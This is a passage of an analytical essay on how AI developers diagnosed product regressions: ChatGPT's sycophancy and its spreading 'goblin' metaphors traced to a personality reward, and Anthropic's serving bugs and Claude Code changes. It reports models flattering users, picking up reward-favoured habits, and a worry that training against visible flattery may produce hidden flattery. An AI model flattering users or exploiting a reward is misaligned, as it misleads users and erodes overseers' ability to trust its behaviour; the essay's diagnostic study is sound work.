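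### New rules and later models

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to stop a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try updates early, and explain known limitations in its release notes. Sycophancy tests don't detect other side-effects, however, and later that year OpenAI was surprised again when a reward for a playful style helped cause ChatGPT to mention goblins often in its answers.

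For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

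A model trained to lower a sycophancy score should do well on a similar one, so the fixed test is weak evidence on its own. The figures from real conversations are more informative, though they also depend on how OpenAI recognises sycophancy. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that subtler flattery would be a large improvement on the blatant kind, but warns that training against the visible behaviour may eventually produce flattery that users don't notice, a possibility neither set of figures can rule out.

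Outside researchers have also found progress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, describes a study from City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These studies looked at vulnerable users and did not measure everyday flattery. In an informal test, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* put opposite opinions about social media to ChatGPT in separate conversations. It qualified both opinions, but began its replies with "I agree with part of that" and "Broadly, yes".

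OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but after users protested, it kept the model for paying customers until 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of customers used it, or about 800,000 people according to Liberal.gr, citing *TechCrunch*. Digital Trends reports that at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o had been filed by October 2026.

Measurements of a model can also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, both in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's interface for software developers. When the researchers retested the developer interface two months later, the behaviour they had measured was completely reversed. They could not trace the reversal to a cause because they had no record of what OpenAI changed in between.

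## How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

A year after the flattering update, OpenAI published a fuller account of another side-effect, ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes several examples that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins." OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward signal meant to make one optional personality more playful.

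### The first counts

The investigation began in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff checked for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI writes that this did not look especially alarming at the time.

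These percentages don't show how often readers met the words. A rise of 175% multiplies a rate by 2.75, which could mean 11 answers in 10,000 instead of 4. A simple count also includes answers in which a goblin belongs, such as advice about a fantasy game. For this reason Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose two separate measures. For *N* responses, let *c*ᵢ be 1 if response *i* contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, and let *a*ᵢ be 1 if a human judge finds at least one use of it unnecessary or inappropriate. Then

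incidence = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ

unwarranted incidence = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

OpenAI later looked for other creatures that ChatGPT mentioned too often. It classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

ChatGPT was using "goblin" and "gremlin" before GPT-5.1. In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the language blogger Ace Linguist reports finding "gremlin" in a chat with GPT-4o from November 2024 and "goblin" in one from March 2025, though one person's chats can't show how common the words were. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes produces, so a reward could explain why the words spread but not where they came from. Ace Linguist suspects they came from posts on Tumblr and Reddit, whose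 users often call themselves goblins, but admits that this is a guess.

### Comparing groups of users

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI compared users who had chosen different personalities. A personality is a setting that changes ChatGPT's tone through its system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described an enthusiastic, playful mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

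Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

all others: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from everyone else.

The reward is only one possible explanation for this correlation. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more often about fantasy games, and the prompt encourages whimsical language. Comparing model versions helps to separate these possibilities. The table uses figures from a chart that OpenAI published.

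| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

Goblin mentions under Nerdy rose about fortyfold. If the Nerdy prompt stayed the same between the two versions, it cannot explain the rise by itself. Nerdy users are also unlikely to have become forty times more interested in goblins within months. A change in the model's training is a much more likely cause.

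OpenAI also argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this argument reasonable but not enough, because the vocabulary comes from internet culture. The two explanations are compatible, since the model could have learned to call things goblins from online writing, and training could then have made it do so far more often.

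OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's thinking version dropped. This intervention is better evidence than the comparison of users, but it tested only the effect of offering the personality, because the model's weights stayed the same. If former Nerdy users had then seen goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. The remaining third came from conversations that did not use the Nerdy prompt.

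### The audit of the reward signal

To find out what had changed in training, OpenAI's staff looked at answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They used Codex, the company's programming tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. For a given reward signal and dataset, the quantity of interest is

uplift = average score with a creature word − average score without one

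One signal stood out immediately, the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task prevents differences between tasks from distorting the result. Answers to a request for a fantasy story may both mention goblins and score highly for playfulness, and a comparison across all tasks would then make mentioning goblins appear to raise the reward even if it had no effect.

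The comparison doesn't show that the word itself caused the higher score. An answer that calls an oven a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, and those may have raised the score. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in finished answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The habit would spread in much the same way in either case, because when a score applies to a whole answer, training makes all the words in a high-scoring answer more likely, including those that didn't raise the score. The distinction matters more for the fix, because if general playfulness raised the score, the next reward for playfulness could make some other word too common.

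The percentage also does not show how large the uplift was or how many datasets the audit covered. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the reward did not depend on creature words and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would show a positive uplift about 1.3% of the time. That figure is slightly too low, because the staff picked the most striking signal from those they examined. But chance is still a poor explanation, because the signal they picked belonged to the personality in which the goblins were concentrated.

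### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the audit could not explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. To see whether the style was transferring, staff tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose in both cases at the same time and by nearly the same proportion.

A model uses the same weights whichever prompt it receives, which makes this kind of transfer possible. As a simplified picture, suppose that the odds of the model writing "goblin" at some point in an answer are

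odds = e^(*a* + *b*)

where *a* depends on the prompt and *b* is a general readiness to use the word. If training under the Nerdy prompt raises only *a* for that prompt, other conversations don't change. If it raises *b* by 0.7, the odds roughly double everywhere, whether they started at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Nothing in the Nerdy reward would push training towards the first result, because it never scored answers written without the prompt. Researchers have found broader changes of this kind after fine-tuning models on narrow sets of examples.

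The figures for finished models do not show equal proportional growth across personalities. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew about fortyfold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under Default, and they fell under Professional. A general increase large enough to explain the Default figure would leave a further increase of about 24-fold under Nerdy unexplained. The ranking of the personalities by growth suggests that the habit spread mostly to other playful or informal styles. Growth may have been equal during one stage of training before later stages reduced it in more serious conversations, or the training tasks may have differed from what users ask. Both sets of figures show that the habit spread outside Nerdy, though to different extents, and OpenAI does not discuss the discrepancy.

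Creature words became more common both with and without the prompt, but this correlation doesn't prove that the Nerdy signal caused both increases. Some other part of training could have caused them. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy signal stood out from the rest, but ruling it out would require a training run without that signal.

### Why GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even compared with GPT-5.4's traffic after Nerdy was removed. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in its training process. A reward for playful style favours some answers that contain a creature word, so the model produces more of them. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them becomes even more likely to use the word. Unlike Facebook's feedback loop,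 which depended on people changing what they posted, this one can run before any user sees the model.

The word can persist after the developer removes the reward. In a hypothetical case, a model writes 1,000 playful answers, 20 of which mention a goblin, and the developer keeps the 250 highest-scoring answers for fine-tuning. Because the reward favours goblins, half of the goblin answers are kept, compared with about a quarter of the others. The fine-tuning set therefore has 10 goblin answers out of 250, which doubles the rate from 2% to 4%. A new model that learns to imitate this set will tend to start at about 4%, even if the developer has since deleted the reward. If the developer also leaves the Nerdy prompt out of the examples, nothing in them links the word to that prompt.

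When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it was too late to keep them out. These examples could have passed on the habit, but the search doesn't establish whether they came from Nerdy training or how much they contributed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was still active during part of GPT-5.5's training. It could have been, because a company can train a model for a personality it later decides not to release. The habit may therefore have come from old data, the reward, or both.

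OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company instructed the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's request clearly called for it. According to Gizmodo, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words.

### The experiment that is missing

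OpenAI does not report a training run that differed only in leaving out the Nerdy reward. To make this comparison, engineers could start from a copy of the model saved just before personality training, continue training it several times with the reward and several times without, and count creature words in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. If the words became common only in the runs with the reward, the reward would be the cause of the spread. A second pair of runs, with and without the creature words in the fine-tuning data, would test whether the words reached GPT-5.5 through that data.

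The repair could not answer these questions, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together.

The diagnosis is still better supported than OpenAI's explanation of the flattering update. This time the company identified a particular reward, showed that it tended to score the unwanted words higher, and found those words in the next model's training data. The account is weakest on how much of the habit outside Nerdy came from the Nerdy reward.

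### What people outside OpenAI could find

According to Mother Jones, Wired was the first to report the instruction in Codex, on 28 April 2026. Outsiders tried to work out the cause before OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Each model was given three prompts, ten times each: name a creature starting with G, choose a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", and suggest topics for a conversation about fantasy. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in none of its 30 answers. GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" as its favourite word eight times out of ten. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* treats the results as evidence against an artefact of training from human feedback, which should have shown up in the tests, and leans towards a weak effect that coding personas sometimes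 brought out.

That conclusion was mostly wrong, and the test shows why a habit like this is difficult to reproduce. The prompts asked about creatures and words, whereas ChatGPT mentioned goblins in metaphors about other subjects. Most prompts also allowed only a one-word answer, which is too short for a metaphor. Ten attempts would also usually miss a word that appears in only 1% of answers.

LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, plotted the use of creature words in its own traffic, which had no instruction against them, and confirmed that the habit was real. The tone of a conversation also seemed to matter. Ace Linguist, who writes to Codex in an authoritative voice, had never seen it mention goblins and suspected that casual language prompted it to do so. One reader of the blog post, who had instructed GPT-5.5 to have a wry sense of humour, reported that it mentioned goblins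 every other turn in one conversation after the reader said they liked them.

The blogger Scott Alexander came closest to guessing the cause. He suggested that a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and that a quirk of training had exaggerated their feedback. He was right that training had rewarded a style, but OpenAI traced the preference to a reward for a personality and did not mention raters who liked goblins. Outsiders could measure how often the words appeared, but only OpenAI had the reward scores and training data needed to test an explanation.

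### Why a harmless quirk is useful for studying diagnosis

A computer can count every "goblin" in millions of answers without anyone having to judge them, whereas to count sycophancy, someone must first decide whether the user was right. "Goblin" is also rare enough in ordinary conversation that a modest increase stands out, and anyone with a collection of answers can repeat the count. Because mentioning goblins does little harm, OpenAI could publish a command that removes the instruction against them from Codex, which lets users see how GPT-5.5 behaves without it. A company could hardly do the same for an instruction that kept a model from giving dangerous advice.

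The same kind of reward could spread a habit that can't be detected by counting a word, such as sounding more certain than the evidence allows. OpenAI would then need a person or another model to sort confident answers from overconfident ones, and sorting errors would make the comparison less reliable. Even with goblins, OpenAI might not have included the word in its first count if one researcher had not happened to notice it and asked colleagues to look.

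*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips to catastrophic lengths. According to the essay, the creature metaphors were a shortcut to the Nerdy reward and then spread to other conversations. The essay acknowledges that the catastrophic version also requires autonomous goals and a drive to acquire resources. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests either, so the case supports the comparison only in showing that training can strengthen behavior a reward's designers never meant to encourage.

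### Whether the habit ended

Jeremy Laird of PC Gamer compared the Codex instruction to a sticking plaster and doubted that OpenAI had dealt with the root cause. He was right about GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's changes to the reward and the training data, which were aimed at the cause, came too late for that model. The company's account gives no figures for a model trained after those changes.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT from 6 August 2026. It is unclear whether they mention goblins less often. Wu and colleagues reviewed research and public discussion of verbal tics up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer. Some users reported clearer prose and others repeated earlier complaints, often without saying which model or prompt they had used. A fair test would send the same casual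 requests to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and a later model, without any instruction about creatures, and count the mentions of goblins in several thousand answers from each.

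## Two periods in which Claude's answers got worse

OpenAI traced both the flattering update and the goblins to training, but a model can also start giving worse answers without being retrained, because people reach it through other software. Serving software runs the model on specialised chips and selects each word of the answer. Product software controls what the model receives, such as the system prompt and the earlier conversation. Anthropic has published two postmortems about faults in these layers. The first, from September 2025, covers three faults in how Claude was served. The second, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers three changes to Claude Code, a tool that reads, writes and runs code for programmers. Anthropic did not trace either problem to the model's training, and in both periods users complained for weeks before the company could explain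 what was wrong.

### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

Claude is a family of models called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, each with version numbers. The three faults affected different models on different dates.

| Fault | Began | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
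| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change in how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the servers meant for long ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

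Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request reached the wrong server was likely to stay there for the rest of the conversation. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much less common on Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18% of requests, and on Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%. Two users could therefore accurately report opposite experiences. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests, or how much worse the answers were.

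The corrupted output came from a misconfigured speed optimisation on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, or a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. This was the easiest of the three faults to recognise, because a computer can search English answers for Thai characters. Anthropic later added a check of that kind.

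### How the likeliest word went missing

The compiler bug was much harder to trace. It affected the step where the serving software draws the next token from the most likely candidates. On TPUs, Claude calculates the probabilities across many chips, so the software has to collect the results from them and sort them.

Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, while the TPU's processor natively uses 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. The compiler, a program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, sometimes converted an operation to 32 bits because it ran faster that way. As a result, the token calculated to be most likely could differ from one step to another.

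Suppose the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. In this range the 16-bit format can hold only multiples of about 0.002, so both round to 0.4004. A step that works in 16 bits may therefore rank either candidate first, while a step that works in 32 bits always ranks the one with 0.4012 first. If the software combines results from both steps, the most likely token can disappear from the list.

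In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed this at a temperature of zero, where the software should always choose the most likely token, and added a workaround. By August 2025 they had found the mismatch in precision, and on 26 August they released a rewrite of the token-selection code that corrected it. They removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

It had been masking another bug, in an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the *k* most likely tokens. The operation saves time by allowing mistakes among the least likely ones, which hardly matter. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token.

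| Period | Precision mismatch | Top-k bug | Workaround | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to August 2025 | Present | Present | In place | Both faults hidden |
| After the August rewrite | Corrected | Present | Removed | Likeliest token sometimes lost |
| After the final repair | Corrected | Avoided | Not needed | Normal selection |

Removing one token from the options can make an answer much worse. If the right token has a probability of 97% and two poor ones have 2% and 1%, removing the right one leaves only the poor ones, and the probability of the first rises from 2% to about 67%.

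The bug's behaviour depended on things that should have made no difference, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Turning on those tools to look for the bug could make it disappear. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Engineers eventually reduced the problem to a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Only the hardware and its compiler differed, which is strong evidence that the bug existed. It is less clear which models the bug affected. Anthropic confirmed it for Haiku 3.5 and found user complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. The company could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use, and ran more of the selection at 32-bit precision.

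InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. The program Anthropic showed for the compiler bug only printed its results without checking them. Hearn's criticism is reasonable, though a unit test would have caught this bug only if it used one of the affected batch sizes and configurations. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the trouble, since engineers have to check every change on all of them.

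Faults like these are common in software that serves language models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, collected 929 bugs from five widely used programs and sorted their causes into 28 types. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, studied silent errors, where the software keeps answering but the answers get worse. Of 70 resolved cases in two open-source programs, about 19% came from numerical precision alone, with no mistake in the logic. In one case that appeared unresolved, a model's score on a standard test fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking in the wrong places.

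In about half of the cases, developers had compared the faulty program with another one they trusted. Gu and colleagues automated this comparison by measuring, for each component of the model,

*R* = ‖*X*ₜ − *Y*‖ / ( ‖*X*ᵣ − *Y*‖ + ε )

Here *X*ₜ is the suspect program's output, *X*ᵣ is the trusted program's output at the same low precision, *Y* is the trusted program's output at full precision, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The bars measure the size of a difference. If *R* is near 1, the suspect program's error is no larger than ordinary rounding would cause. The first component where *R* rises and stays high is probably at fault. The tool identified the right cause on the first attempt in 80% of test cases. But it could not have found Anthropic's routing error, which lay outside the model's calculations.

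### Why a small share of bad answers is hard to detect

Suppose that 10% of Claude's answers normally fail in some way and that 30% fail on the wrong servers. Anthropic published neither figure, so these are assumptions. If a share *a* of requests goes to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate is

0.10 + 0.20*a*

An engineer compares a group of requests from before the fault with an equally large group from after it. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change (80% power). For a normal failure rate *p* and a rise of *d*, each group needs roughly

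*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

| Share of requests affected | Overall failure rate | Rated requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.16% | About 550,000 |
| 16% | 13.2% | About 1,400 |

The affected share is 20 times larger in the second row, so the engineer needs 400 times fewer requests. (A slightly more exact formula gives 556,000 and 1,570.) A person or an automated grader also has to judge every answer, so one comparison at 0.8% takes over a million judgments. Sticky routing increases the number of requests needed, because bad answers cluster in the same conversations and each extra request from a conversation adds less information.

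If the engineer already suspected the long-context servers, she would need to compare only about 60 of their answers with about 60 from the ordinary servers. Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing how to divide the requests for comparison.

Privacy controls also made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic limits when its staff can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from seeing many of the exchanges they needed. The company's evaluations did not help much either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it may still pass the test, although a user would have waited longer and seen the mistake.

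The mixture of symptoms made the reports look like random variation. Some users saw foreign characters while others got poor answers to short questions, and the rates differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change, which had seemed routine.

Complaints are also an unreliable signal because users often report a decline when the company can find none. In 2024, Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that it had found no widespread problem and had not changed the model, as The Decoder reported. In 2023, users had accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The cause may be habituation, in which people get used to what a model does well and begin to notice its flaws. After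 several such waves of complaints, a company may well be slow to believe the next one.

In 2025, some users kept reporting a decline after Anthropic had announced a repair. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that posts about declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1. Some of the posters did not believe the fault was fixed. They may have been right, since Anthropic was still finding and fixing faults in September. However, new weekly usage limits had also annoyed many users around that time.

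Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. These measures suited the faults of 2025 well but were less suited to the next set, which arose in Claude Code before requests reached the model.

### Less reasoning by default

A setting called effort controls how much Claude reasons before it answers. In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with effort set to high by default. Some users found that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks, and users' allowances lasted longer. Anthropic changed the default to medium on 4 March and announced this in a message inside the program.

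Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On 7 April the company reversed the change and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

The company made this decision deliberately, knowing from its tests that quality would fall a little, but it misjudged how much users would mind. The tests averaged over many tasks, so a small average loss could hide a large one for people doing long and difficult engineering work, who complained the loudest.

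### The bug that made Claude forget its reasons

During a programming task, Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made each change. To save time and money, the system also stores the conversation it has already processed in a cache. After a period without activity, the cache expires and the system has to process the whole conversation again.

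On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to make this cheaper. If a user had been away for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, then resume keeping it. A bug made it clear all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude to repair a payment system and then goes to lunch. After she returns, Claude works out that it must not rename a certain file because another program reads it. Two messages later, that reasoning is gone. Claude can still see which files it has edited but not why it left that one alone, so it may rename the file. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappears. Users described the result as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

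The bug probably also used up people's allowances faster. Each time Claude Code removed reasoning, the conversation no longer matched the stored copy, so the system had to process more of it again. But VentureBeat (2026) reports that on the same day, 26 March, Anthropic made users' session limits run down faster during busy weekday hours, and expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Earlier that month, the company had also shortened the time it kept some cached conversations. Users who reached a limit early could not tell from the screen which of these was the cause.

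Staff could not reproduce the forgetfulness at first because two unrelated experiments interfered. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. An engineer who sees nothing wrong in the company's internal version would normally try the public one next, but the display change hid the bug in most of those tests too, so they seemed to confirm the first result.

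The bug went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by employees. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which is longer than a typical automated test waits. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. It later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the other code that the change depended on, while Opus 4.6 did not.

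Anthropic does not give the share of sessions affected. It may have been small, since the display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The account of the mechanism is still convincing, because clearing the reasoning on every turn would produce the behaviour that users reported.

### Removing one line at a time

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the company released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

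During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines of the prompt and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the brevity instruction lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

A drop of 3% is easy to miss, and chance can also make one appear when quality hasn't changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show how to detect small losses with fewer tests by giving both versions of a model the same tasks and looking only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the old version solves and *c* the number that only the new one solves. If quality has not changed, *b* and *c* should be about equal, like the numbers of heads and tails in a series of coin flips. If *b* is much larger than *c*, that is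 evidence of a decline.

Suppose each version solves about half of the tasks, and on 10% of the tasks one version succeeds and the other fails. With the same power and significance as before, detecting a drop of three percentage points takes about 870 tasks if both versions attempt the same ones, or about 4,400 per version if each attempts separate tasks.

Anthropic does not report how many tasks its evaluation contained or how many lines and evaluations it tried. Engineers who make 20 comparisons at 5% significance should expect about one false alarm even if no line does any harm. The drop appeared in two models, which makes an accident less likely. One evaluation was enough reason to delete an instruction that offered little benefit, but it is weaker evidence for the exact size of the drop. Anthropic also writes that the line harmed results in combination with other changes to the prompt,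 so its effect might differ in another prompt. Similarly, the training changes behind ChatGPT's flattery may have mattered only together.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continue the ablations, and release risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get.

### What users found in their own records

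Some users investigated without waiting for the company. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis with the same totals, argues that Claude began to edit code before reading enough of it. benvanik explained that Claude had written the text from his data.

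| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

This is good evidence that Claude behaved differently in these sessions, but the dates do not fit the postmortem very well. Claude was already reading only 2.8 files per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort, so something else must have contributed. It may have been "adaptive thinking", introduced by Anthropic on 9 February, which lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, or a change in the work itself. The first period also contains far fewer edits than the last, roughly 1,200 compared with 15,000, so a few unusual tasks could have affected its figures more.

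benvanik blamed a different change, which hid Claude's reasoning from users. It began on 5 March and reached every session by 12 March, as the quality of the work fell. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered that this setting only affected the display and did not reduce the reasoning. The logs cannot settle the matter, because the lower effort setting arrived in the same week and could have produced the same pattern. Part of the other evidence is also less impressive than it looks. A script that caught Claude trying to stop work too early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user had written the script in response to those incidents.

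The same records offered little support for the popular theory that Claude got worse when the servers were busy. After the reasoning was hidden, the estimated amount of it was about 18% lower outside working hours than during them. The analysis still concludes that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load, because the estimates varied more from hour to hour than before. That is possible, but the variation could also come from having very few observations for some hours, or from the user's workload, which had grown enormously.

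A more widely shared claim relied on a bad comparison. BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, an independent researcher, pointed out that the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks included in both tests, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance.

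Other evidence points to problems that the postmortem does not cover. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of sloppy work and ignored instructions even though he had set effort to the maximum. The lower default therefore cannot explain his experience, but the caching bug might, since it was active for part of that time. On the forum Hacker News, Cherny, writing as bcherny, examined five transcripts from another user, whose requests had all been sent at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with plenty of reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested a setting that turned it off. Five transcripts are too few to show how common this was, but Cherny, who works at Anthropic, had identified a possible cause that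 is not among the three the company listed.

### Why many users did not believe the explanation

The postmortem confirmed the decline that users had reported. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints had a real basis and that the models themselves were not to blame. The postmortem did not confirm the most common accusation, that Anthropic had secretly made Claude worse because the company lacked computing power.

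The company denied this repeatedly. It told Axios that the new effort setting had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power or with Mythos, a larger model it was testing (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). But the suspicion was not absurd. Anthropic admitted in a statement quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Less reasoning and shorter conversations both save computing power, and therefore money, whatever the reason for introducing them. Outsiders had no access to the discussions that led to the changes.

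The company wrote, unhelpfully, that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the models, but it had knowingly chosen a setting that made the product slightly less capable. The distinction between model and product made no practical difference to people using Claude Code.

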